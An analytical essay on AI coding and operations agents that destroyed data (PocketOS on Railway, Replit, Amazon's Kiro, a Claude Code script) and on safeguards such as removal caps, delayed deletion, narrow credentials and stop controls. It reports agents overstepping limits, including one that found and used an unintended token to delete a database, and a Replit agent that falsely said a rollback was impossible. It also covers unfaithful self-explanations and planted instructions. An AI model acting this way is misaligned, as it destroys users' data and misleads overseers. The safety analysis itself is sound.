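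Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane quoted the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. In both accounts, Crane lost access to the database and all the backups he could see because of one request.

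More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover anything. The recovery came on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. (Leib also calls Cursor Railway's own editor, which it is not.)

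Press reports conflict over how much data PocketOS got back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour but a three-month gap remained. Full recovery is more likely, because Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data and Crane himself announced the recovery. The three-month gap appears in Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery, and Techzine and The Deep Dive may have repeated it.

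#### The same deletion by a customer

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made a similar mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted the one that held the live data, using the same request the agent later used. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

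Abdelwahab argues that a person knows production and staging are different, while an agent often doesn't. That may be true in general, but this customer knew what production data was and still chose the wrong volume. Railway therefore had a warning that did not depend on anything specific to AI. The word "permanent" in the reply also seems inconsistent with the later recovery of PocketOS's data from disaster backups, though it may have meant only that customers could not undo the deletion themselves.

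### Why the agent's "confession" proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote a long apology, which he published as a confession. According to the apology, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had broken every principle it had been given.

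A language model produces such an answer the way it produces any other text. When the agent answered, the conversation already contained the rules, the commands, the news of the deletion and a question that assumed the agent was at fault. An apology listing broken rules is a likely continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion. The model cannot look up the computation that produced its earlier command, because it keeps no record of it.

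Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanations can be misleading. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always came first. The models then chose the first option more often, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Those models are old, and they wrote their explanations before answering. But there is no more reason to trust an explanation that a model writes after the event, in reply to an angry user.

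An investigator could easily check some statements in the confession, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, by reading the session log. But the log could be used to confirm that the agent "guessed" only if it had written down that assumption before acting. To find the cause, an investigator could rerun the same situation a few hundred times, changing one thing at a time, such as the volume's name or the wording of a rule. If the agent deleted the volume in 20% of runs with an ambiguous name and 1% with a clear one, the name would be part of the explanation.

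The rule quoted in the confession also fits the case less well than the apology implies. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what happened, although a sensible person would see that the reason for the rule applied.

Futurism warned that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis, but others took the confession at face value. Darren Guccione, who runs a password-security company, called it revealing in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* and concluded that the real problem was a failure of access control. He is right that the token had far too much access, but the token itself and Railway's account of it are enough to show that without the confession. Neither Cursor, which makes the tool, nor Anthropic, which makes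 the model, had made a public statement when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive reported the recovery.

### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This explanation is another confession and deserves the same caution.

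If the queries did come back empty, the empty results had at least two possible explanations. The data might have been missing, or the queries might have gone to the wrong place. The empty replies from AWS's directory were ambiguous in the same way.

The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. He tried anyway and reported, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that the rollback worked. An operator who had believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statements.

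Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible." He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to NDTV, he also said users could restore a backup with one click. This case is better documented than most because the company confirmed the deletion.

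The parties to the Amazon case disagree about much more. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025, according to a summary in The Decoder. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

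Amazon replied that user error, "not AI", caused the interruption. It said a misconfigured role had given broader access than intended. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. It also began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

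The misconfigured role that Amazon cites explains why the tool could delete an environment, but not why it did so, if the newspaper's sources are right, when a smaller repair might have been enough. Amazon is right that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, as Railway's other customer found. But how often it happens also depends on how often whoever holds the access chooses deletion as a repair.

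In March 2026 a similar dispute arose about Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon answered that only one of them involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. The tool did not need credentials, because the engineer had them and acted on its advice. The wiki page had presumably once been correct, so the signal was out of date, like the delayed plan that emptied AWS's directory.

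### Later losses

Reports of agents destroying data continued through 2026, but the public evidence for each is thinner than for PocketOS or Replit. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had erased a finished season.

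A case from September has more technical detail, although it depends on one Reddit post that its author later deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer asked the agent Claude Code to rebuild a mirror, a second copy of a project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script, based on an older copy with 7,332 files. The new script's safeguard for linked folders did not cover the folders nested inside them. The script removed 55,550 files from the live project in 103 seconds, for a net loss of 48,218. The loss included the records git needed to restore them.

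That is about 540 files a second. Someone who was watching and took ten seconds to react would still have lost more than 5,000. The developer admitted not using GitHub, an online service for storing code, or anything else that would have allowed a quick recovery.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such losses. The count shows that these failures are not confined to a few famous examples, but without the total number of tasks given to agents, it doesn't show how often they occur.

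### Model error, permission and infrastructure

"The AI deleted the database" combines three separate problems. The agent made a bad choice, its credentials let it carry out that choice, and the underlying system made the result hard to undo. The table sorts the accounts of the people involved, including one from a Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume and didn't mention an agent.

| Case | Bad choice | Excessive permission | Weak infrastructure |
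|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent deleted a volume to fix a credential mismatch | Token for web addresses could delete anything in the account | Deletion ran at once and removed visible backups too |
| Railway's other customer | Customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes | None reported | The same immediate deletion |
| Replit | Agent changed live data during a freeze | Development agent could alter the live database | Development and live databases not automatically separated |
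| Kiro | Agent deleted and recreated an environment, according to the Financial Times | Misconfigured role, according to Amazon | No compulsory peer review before the event |
| 48,218 files | Agent's script deleted nested live folders | Agent could delete the whole live project | No usable copy elsewhere |

The chance of a permanent loss is the product of three chances: that the agent wrongly chooses a destructive action, that its credentials permit the action, and that nobody can undo the result. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete something in one task in 10,000, its credentials allow half of those deletions, and a fifth of the deletions that go through can't be reversed. One task in 100,000 then causes a permanent loss. Halving any one of the three chances, through a better model, narrower credentials or better backups, would halve that rate.

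Companies naturally emphasise the causes that someone else controls. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role instead of its agent, and Abdelwahab wrote at length about how agents misread their tasks. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, although his company had stored the token where the agent could find it. All three may be right about the failure they describe, because removing any one of several causes would have prevented each loss.

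The PocketOS agent also weakened the separation between what an agent chooses to do and what it is permitted to do. It apparently could not have deleted the volume with only the credentials Crane meant it to have, but it searched for another token and used it. An older program would have stopped with an error message, which in this case would have protected the data. The resourcefulness that lets an agent look for better evidence during an outage can therefore also widen its access.

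### How well agents diagnose and repair outages

Before a company lets an agent handle outages, it needs to know both the risk of losses like these and how often the agent finds and fixes the fault.

*OpenRCA* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, tests only diagnosis. It contains 335 failures from three companies' software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and records of requests. An agent must identify some combination of which component failed, when and why, and it scores only if every requested part is right. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5, solved 11.3% of the cases. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 35% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ran the PocketOS agent. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, so current agents may score higher.

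Other tests let agents act. For *ITBench* (2025), Jha and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere put faults into a running test system and asked agents to deal with them. The agents resolved 13.8% of the scenarios that involved keeping services running. *AIOpsLab* (2025), a Microsoft-led project by Chen and colleagues, tests whether agents can detect, locate, explain or repair a fault. The best agent solved nearly 60% of all the problems and just over half of the repair problems. The scores can't be compared directly, because detecting a fault counts as a success in AIOpsLab but not in ITBench. Both sets of results come from models that are now well out of date.

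The researchers know the right answer in these tests because they introduced the fault themselves or had a record of its cause. A real outage may have several causes, as AWS's did, and sometimes nobody agrees on the cause for days. Test systems are often small demonstration applications, such as a hotel-booking site with no real guests, so a destructive repair harms no one. If a test checks only whether the alarms stop, an agent could pass by deleting a database and creating an empty one in its place.

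But tests can also make agents look worse than they would be at work. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit to an agent that names the right server but the wrong minute, though an engineer would still find that answer useful. Engineers often start by looking for recent changes. Since bad changes trigger so many metastable failures, an agent that lists the latest ones within seconds could help even if it understands little about the system.

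Companies that sell agents report much better results. When AWS announced its DevOps Agent in December 2025, it estimated that the agent had identified the cause of over 86% of the thousands of internal problems passed to it. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, engineers recreated a complicated network and login fault, and the agent found the cause in under 15 minutes, which AWS said would usually take an experienced engineer hours. These are a seller's figures without a comparison group, and finding the cause is only part of a recovery. They still make it plausible that agents save time, since an agent can read logs from dozens of services much faster than an engineer can.

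#### Advising and acting

The accuracy an agent needs depends on whether it acts on its own diagnosis. Suppose an engineer working alone needs 40 minutes to find a fault and 20 to repair it. An agent that advises her takes five minutes to suggest a cause, and she takes five to check it. The outage lasts 30 minutes if the agent is right and 70 if it is wrong, which is ten minutes longer than if she had worked alone.

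If the agent carries out the repair itself, the incident takes ten minutes when the agent is right and 160 minutes when it is wrong, including 90 minutes the engineer has to spend undoing the damage before she can start on the original fault.

| How often the agent is right | Average outage if it advises | Average outage if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | 123 minutes |
| 35% | 56 minutes | 108 minutes |
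| 67% | 43 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 86% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 18 minutes |

In this invented example, an outage lasts 60 minutes without an agent. An agent that only gives advice shortens the average outage if it is right more than a quarter of the time, but one that acts has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Letting the agent act is better than asking for its advice only if it is right more than about 82% of the time. That threshold would be lower for repairs that are easy to undo, such as restarting a server, and far higher for deletions.

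The calculation assumes that the engineer can tell good advice from bad in five minutes. If she accepts wrong advice as readily as users accept permission prompts, an agent that only advises is effectively the same as one that acts on its own after a short delay.

### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness appeared earlier, considered what happens to that kind of judgement. She drew her five ironies from research on people working with automation and AI, and they apply to the shop roughly as follows.

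| Endsley's irony | What it could mean for the shop's engineer |
|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | The agent handles familiar faults well and fails on one that needs knowledge of the business |
| The more intelligent and adaptive an AI is, the less people understand it | A new model replaces the old one, and her experience of how the agent treats a disk alarm no longer applies |
| The more capable an AI is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings | She stops keeping her own notes and checks because she rarely needs them |
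| The more intelligent an AI is, the more obscure its limits and biases are | She cannot tell in advance which faults she should keep away from it |
| The more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it | A fluent wrong diagnosis reads just like a fluent right one |

Endsley published the paper in 2023, before these agents were in common use, and did not test the ironies on engineers who supervise them. Her claim that AI is not very intelligent is the most out of date. On OpenRCA alone, the best score roughly tripled in about a year. But her other four ironies get stronger as AI improves, so the same progress could make them more of a problem.

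The cases above most clearly support the point about natural communication. Replit's agent made its false claim about the rollback in the same plain English it used for everything else. PocketOS's agent produced an apology so well organised that newspapers printed it as an explanation. The radio altimeter, by contrast, displayed only a number, −8 feet, which a pilot would not have mistaken for a reasoned judgment.

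Yet an agent's command of language could also help with some of the difficulties Bainbridge described. An agent that monitored the instruments could perhaps have given the returning captain of flight 447 the short record he lacked. But Endsley's irony makes it important that the operator can trace each statement to a reading or a log entry. The operator can easily check "I removed servers 2, 5 and 7 at 2:41", but "The servers were faulty" is the agent's inference and needs separate evidence.

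### Hochstein's forecast

Lorin Hochstein, the software reliability engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, predicts that agents will create a new kind of incident. In these outages, an agent will try to repair a fault, fail, and leave responders to deal with the original fault and also untangle what the agent did. The public cases so far only partly resemble this prediction. At PocketOS and Replit, the agent caused the loss during ordinary development work, and nobody had asked it to end an outage.

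The forecast could come true in the shop when an agent responds to failing orders at three in the morning. It restarts two servers, changes a time limit, sends traffic away from a third server and empties a cache, but orders keep failing. When the engineer takes over, each of the four changes may be harmless, helpful or harmful, and some may matter only in combination. Even if she considers only whether to keep or reverse each change, there are 16 possible combinations. Emptying the cache may also have overloaded the database, so orders could now be failing for a different reason than they were at first.

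Abdelwahab gives the idea some support from Railway's experience. He writes that a person who realises she has made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no figures. People also keep going when they should stop, as the captains of the *Crown Princess* did.

Engineers may also overestimate how often agents botch repairs, because they see only the failures. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 repairs a year, fail in 50, and make things worse in 20 of those. The engineers handle only the 50 failures, and in 40% of them they have to undo damage the agents caused. Their complaints could be reasonable even if the agents made the company's customers much better off.

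One advantage of an agent over a tired engineer is that the program running its commands can record each one with the exact time. Engineers working by hand in the middle of the night often forget what they typed. If the record is complete and quick to read, undoing an agent's failed repair may take less time than undoing a person's. Incident reports could settle this if they separated the time spent on the original fault from the time spent undoing failed repairs, for both agents and people.

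## Limits on what automation may do unchecked

An engineer who has to untangle an agent's failed repair has less work if the agent could change only a little before someone looked. Designers can arrange this in advance, for an AI agent or a simple control program, by making it go through the same steps for every action. In pseudocode, a program written in ordinary words, the steps could be:

```
to carry out an action because of a signal:
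    if the signal is old, implausible, unconfirmed
        or about something else: ask
    estimate how much the action would change
    if nobody could undo the change: ask
    if this change plus other recent ones would exceed the cap
        or leave too little capacity: ask
    save the current state
    repeat until the whole action is done:
        if the stop switch is on: stop
        act on one small part, wait, measure the result
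        if the result is worse or unclear: undo that part and ask
        if the problem is gone: stop and report
        otherwise: continue with the next part
```

"Ask" means the automation does nothing more until a person decides. The people who run the system set the cap, and the automation cannot change it.

### One server and one database

Suppose the shop's server 4 misses three health checks. The control program tests it over a second network and gets no reply, while the other nine servers respond. Removing it would leave enough capacity, the cap allows one removal, and an engineer could put it back in a minute. The program saves the list of active servers, removes server 4 and waits. One request in ten had been failing, and now none are, so the program stops and leaves a report for the morning.

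Suppose the AI agent needs disk space and believes the database "orders-copy" is a leftover. Judging by the past month's access log, nobody seems to need it. But deleting it would permanently erase a whole database, so the procedure requires the agent to ask the engineer first. She checks with the finance staff, learns that they still need the copy, and moves it to another disk.

A small trial would not have caught this mistake. The finance staff open the copy once a year, so the agent could have blocked access to it for a week without anyone complaining. A trial reveals only damage that appears before it ends, so checking whether anyone can undo the action has to come first.

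### What a cap changes

In the ten-server example, where three wrong removals overload the rest, a cap of one removal leaves nine servers handling about 89 requests a second each. A cap of two leaves eight handling exactly 100 each, with no margin for an increase in traffic.

The cap has a drawback when three servers really are faulty and fail every request they get. The seven healthy servers can answer at most 700 of the 800 requests a second.

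| Removals allowed | Faulty servers still in use | Requests failing each second |
|---|---|---|
| Three, with the healthy servers refusing what they can't handle | 0 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 100 |
| One | 2 | 178 |

A cap of one therefore causes 78 extra failures a second, or about 93,000 in the 20 minutes an engineer might take to respond. Late at night, when there are 300 requests a second, the same cap causes 67 of them to fail each second, though the healthy servers could easily have answered them.

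A rule that sets a minimum remaining capacity adapts to the load. If the shop must keep enough servers for the current load plus 10%, the program can remove one server at the busy time and six at night. But this rule depends on measuring the load correctly. If a network fault prevents customers from reaching the shop, the load appears to fall, and the rule permits more removals just before the customers come back. A fixed cap doesn't depend on the measured load, so it makes sense to have both.

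A rate limit caps how many changes automation can make in a given time. The program also has to alert someone, because the limit alone only delays the damage. At one wrong removal an hour, the busy shop is overloaded two hours after the first one. The limit must also count the right thing, since a limit of one deletion an hour would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through a single request.

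After its October 2025 outage, AWS promised a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one network load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover away from an availability zone, a separate group of data centres. AWS gave neither the size of the limit nor a date, and there seems to be no public account of how it has performed. Because the limit applies to each load balancer, a shared fault could still make thousands of them remove the permitted amount at once. If the limit were 20%, each customer would lose at most a fifth of its capacity. Many could survive that loss, but the busy shop could not do so safely.

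A minimum can also trigger a larger removal instead of blocking one. AWS's *Elastic Load Balancing capabilities for application availability* (2022) introduced a setting for the minimum number of healthy machines. When the number in one zone drops below that minimum, the load balancer stops sending requests to the zone. This is useful if the zone is broken, but if the health checks are wrong, the load balancer stops using a whole zone because of several false readings.

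### Confirming first, then trying a small part

Checking a signal against a second source fails when both sources share a fault, and is impossible when the second source is down. If the second source doesn't respond, the program should treat the signal as unconfirmed and ask a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, suggests having a second AI agent check new tasks against policy. If both agents run the same language model, they may misread a database name in the same way.

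Staged action means changing one server or a small share of the traffic before the rest. It protects more the longer the automation waits before continuing. A short trial can catch a setting that breaks everything, but it will often miss one that causes only occasional failures. Suppose a new setting makes one request in 1,000 fail, and the program tries it on 1% of the shop's 800 requests a second. In one minute it tests 480 requests, and there is a 62% chance that none fails. After ten minutes that chance is below 1%.

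The part of the system where a change is tried first may also differ from the rest. A change that works on the newest server can fail on the oldest, so the trial should include both.

### Keeping a way back

Before changing anything, automation should save the last known good state, meaning settings that have worked in practice. A rule against deleting the active address plan, or the last one that worked, would have blocked the deletion that started AWS's outage. But a saved state goes out of date. A list of addresses from last month may include machines the company has since switched off, and restoring last night's copy of a database at six in the evening loses the day's orders.

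With delayed deletion, a system accepts a deletion request but keeps the data for a while in case somebody objects. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its programming interface. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Railway's 48-hour delay in deleting volumes has since confused some customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon describes deleting a leftover volume and getting a message that it was deleted, although it stayed on the list. After five different attempts, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service, meirelon reported a fault. The first deletion had worked, and the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. Railway had not mentioned the delay in the message,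 and its dashboard did not show volumes without a service, so meirelon could not see or cancel the deletion there. In August 2026, another customer also mistook the delay for a fault, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*.

An AI agent that deletes a volume and sees that it is still there could easily conclude, wrongly, that the deletion failed and try something more drastic. A reply such as "scheduled for deletion on Thursday" would make it clear to both people and agents that the deletion is pending.

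The delay before deletion can also block legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer could not reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. Railway replied that customers could not force the deletion themselves. Railway could fix this by not counting data that is waiting for deletion towards the limit.

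None of these threads describes anyone rescuing data, but a customer who cancels a deletion through the link Railway emails has little reason to write to support. Only Railway could say how often customers do this. The costs in the threads are small compared with losing a live database. Meirelon's unwanted volume cost about two cents a month.

Delayed deletion works only if someone notices the deletion in time. A volume deleted at six on Friday evening is permanently deleted at six on Sunday evening. The delay also doesn't apply if an agent connects to the database and deletes every order, because the volume itself remains.

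Separate backups cover that case, provided the agent's credentials can't reach them. They fail if the copying stopped months ago without anyone noticing, or if new copies of damaged data have replaced all the good ones. Operators can find out by restoring a backup to a spare machine now and then and checking that the orders are there.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what an agent can reach and for how long. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that an agent get extra rights only when it needs them for a high-impact action. They also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own rights. A system should check permission at each request, since a check only at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

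If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired, the agent could not have used it. Expiry protects against forgotten tokens in this way, but a ten-minute token still lasts long enough for a nine-second deletion. Only giving the token narrower rights protects against misuse during the task.

AWS's DevOps Agent shows how a provider can combine these limits. Until 25 August 2026 it could investigate faults but not change anything. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new version and quoted its documentation. The customer's role sets the most the agent could ever do. AWS keeps a list of operations that the agent supports, and an operator has to approve each change. The agent then gets temporary credentials for that change alone:

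permitted = what the role allows ∩ what AWS supports ∩ what the operator approved

The symbol ∩ means that an operation must be in all three sets. The agent also will not delete resources such as databases, even if the role allows it and the operator approves. The operator must delete them herself, with her own credentials.

Takayama found that AWS's ready-made role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. A customer who uses it depends on AWS to apply the other limits correctly. Writing a narrower role gives the customer some protection if AWS makes a mistake. AWS advises read-only permissions if the role is only for investigation.

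Microsoft's comparable product, Azure SRE Agent, can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. If it lacks a permission, an administrator can authorise it to act on their behalf for one task, after which it returns to its usual permissions.

Short-lived credentials have a serious weakness during an outage, because someone has to issue new ones. On the night of AWS's outage, the service that issues temporary credentials had errors until 1:19 a.m., and again for an hour and a half that morning. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 a.m., and some had trouble even with the root credential, the most powerful one an account has. An engineer whose access expired at midnight might have been unable to help. A company can keep an emergency credential for outages, but it must work without the usual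 sign-in system. Because this credential is powerful and long-lived, it should be stored where no agent can read it, with an alarm that sounds whenever anyone uses it.

### Which actions merit a person's approval

The six agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and list system resets and the deletion of critical records among those that require human approval. For a running system, the time available also matters.

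| Action | If there is time to ask | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, small: restart one server | Act and report | Act and report |
| Easy to undo, large: move half the traffic | Ask, or act in stages | Act up to the cap and call someone |
| Hard to undo, small: delete one customer's record | Ask | Leave it |
| Hard to undo, large: discard an overheating chemical batch | Ask | Act only if designers approved this response in advance and built in the validation |

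If automation may take small actions unchecked, the definition of "small" has to account for effects on other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that, when a user asked it to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. Removing one entry from a list would pass any sensible cap on the size of an action, but this removal was irreversible and hurt someone who had no say in it.

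When an agent asks a person to approve a repair, the outage continues until the person answers. Suppose the outage costs $200 a minute and the person takes 15 minutes, so asking costs $3,000. Suppose also that 5% of the agent's repairs are wrong and the person catches half of those. If a wrong repair costs $20,000, asking prevents an average loss of $500 and isn't worth the delay. If a wrong repair destroys a database worth $1 million, asking prevents an average loss of $25,000 and is worth it.

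Asking for approval of every action makes approval a weaker safeguard, because people readily approve routine prompts. Microsoft argues in a post on designing such agents that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. It recommends keeping human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions and making more of the others safe to automate.

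The default setting often determines whether a person must approve an automated action. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which Azure SRE Agent proposes infrastructure changes and waits for approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and reports. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, so a team that leaves the setting alone could get the opposite of the recommendation. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails without approval unless the team adds other rules, because the mode covers only infrastructure.

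Microsoft suggests starting with Review for two to four weeks, then letting the agent act alone in situations where people always approve. That trial may be too short. A fault that occurs three times a week leads to only 12 proposals in four weeks, and an agent that is wrong 22% of the time would still get all 12 right in about one in 20 such trials. A perfect approval record also means little if people approve without reading. Rehearsing the fault on a test system could provide more cases, with known answers.

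The official advice is stricter than either provider's. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most repairs to a live system. A company could follow both by letting the agent investigate freely but change only what is easy to restore.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

An instruction in a prompt is part of the text the model uses to decide what to do next. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model may misread the instruction, give more weight to its task, or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has planted in a log file. The six agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

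A permission works outside the model, so it holds regardless of what the model writes or infers. When an agent asks to delete a volume, the storage system checks what the credential allows and refuses if deletion isn't included. If the agent instead has only an instruction not to delete volumes, and obeys it 99.9% of the time, it will make about ten deletions in 10,000 occasions when deletion looks useful, all of which a correct permission would block.

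Replit's agent changed a database during a freeze that was enforced only by an instruction. If the company had replaced the agent's credential with a read-only one during the freeze, the database would have rejected the change.

Permissions also have gaps. An agent may find another credential, as at PocketOS, or the permission may be broader than anyone realised. Most permissions are also too coarse for a rule such as "delete only copies that nobody needs", which can be given as an instruction instead. It is therefore worth having both, with permissions set to block any action where the company could not accept a mistake.

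### A stop control that works during an outage

The shop's engineer needs to be able to switch off the control program even when the network, the sign-in page or the program itself is broken, so the stop control should not depend on any of them. In the simplest design, the program could read a file on its own machine before each action and do nothing if the file contains "stop". The engineer could change the file over a separate connection.

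Stopping the program may not stop what it has started. An agent may have scheduled a deletion for tomorrow or left a script running on another machine. The engineer also has to cancel scheduled work, revoke the agent's credentials, and make sure nothing switches the program back on, as Reddit found with its autoscaler.

The program could instead stop whenever it can't reach the engineer's control. That is safer if the program's actions are dangerous, but a broken connection then also turns off the automatic repairs. Stopping is usually the better choice for a program that removes servers, because the shop can run for a while with a faulty server, but it would be dangerous for a program that cools a reactor.

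Manual controls need preparation as well. AWS customers can move traffic out of a failing zone by hand, but AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer* explains that this control is off until someone enables it on each load balancer. The control moves traffic out of only one zone at a time, and AWS tells customers to check the remaining capacity first. An engineer who learns this during an outage loses time she needs. Using the control once on a quiet day would show whether it is on and whether the other zones can carry the load.

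### Safeguards that fail

Every limit described so far either adds automation or gives automation more to depend on. Hochstein raises this objection in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage*. He argues that adding automation to make a system reliable also makes it more complex and harder to understand. The automation removes a familiar kind of failure and introduces others that are rarer but can be much worse. He points out that AWS's velocity control also adds complexity, though he doesn't think that makes it a bad idea.

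Railway's delayed deletion, for example, relies on code that calculates a deletion time and marks the volume. Abdelwahab has published a simplified version of this code. A fault in such a program could cause data to be deleted too early or not at all.

Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how it fails. Suppose the shop has two shared network faults a year, and each causes a three-hour outage if there is no cap on removals. A cap prevents 99 of 100 such outages, but it also blocks correct removals five times a year, causing ten minutes of trouble each time. The cap therefore reduces the yearly trouble from six hours to about 54 minutes, almost all of it from blocked removals. The result would be different if the cap could itself cause a new three-hour outage.

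A cap on removals is unlikely to do that, because it can only prevent removals. Automation that acts to correct other automation is riskier. Reddit's configuration tool restarted a program that engineers had deliberately stopped, and AWS's rollback pointer blocked every repair to the address records. Designers should therefore prefer safeguards that can only refuse or delay an action, and decide beforehand what happens when a safeguard breaks. If the counter behind the removal cap is unavailable, the program should stop removing servers and report the failure.

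The safeguards also differ a lot in complexity. A removal cap needs a counter and a clock. A minimum-capacity rule also needs a reading of the load, and a second agent that reviews the first one's requests needs a language model. Designers can reasonably start with the simplest safeguard and add another only for a failure the first would not catch.

These limits will not cover a failure that nobody imagined. For such cases, Hochstein recommends spare capacity, manual switches, and engineers with enough expertise to know when to use the capacity and switches. Although no rule required it, AWS's staff switched off the health-check failover by hand.

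### Limits that slow recovery

Limits can also prolong an outage. AWS's overloaded management system had caught up by 5:28 a.m., but many customers' requests for new virtual computers still failed with the message "request limit exceeded" because engineers had restricted such requests. The last backlog in the network settings cleared at 10:36, engineers began to relax the restrictions at 11:23, and service returned to normal at 1:50 p.m. Some of those hours were probably unnecessary, but AWS could not know which, and lifting the restrictions all at once might have brought the overload back.

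Takayama's test contains a smaller example. He broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. AWS's agent investigated and proposed adding the rule back, but could not do so because the operation was not on AWS's list of permitted operations. In a second test, where a network route was missing, the agent made the repair after he approved it. In the first case the limit prevented no harm, and an engineer would have had to make the repair manually.

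Designers can reduce the delay by letting the program return servers faster than it removes them. The shop's program might remove one server an hour but return healthy ones every minute, gradually enough not to overload anything behind them. The engineer also needs a quick way to raise the cap on removals. When she has confirmed that three servers are faulty, she could raise it to three for the next ten minutes, after which it goes back to one. The program should record each time she does this, because if she has to do it every week, the cap is too low.
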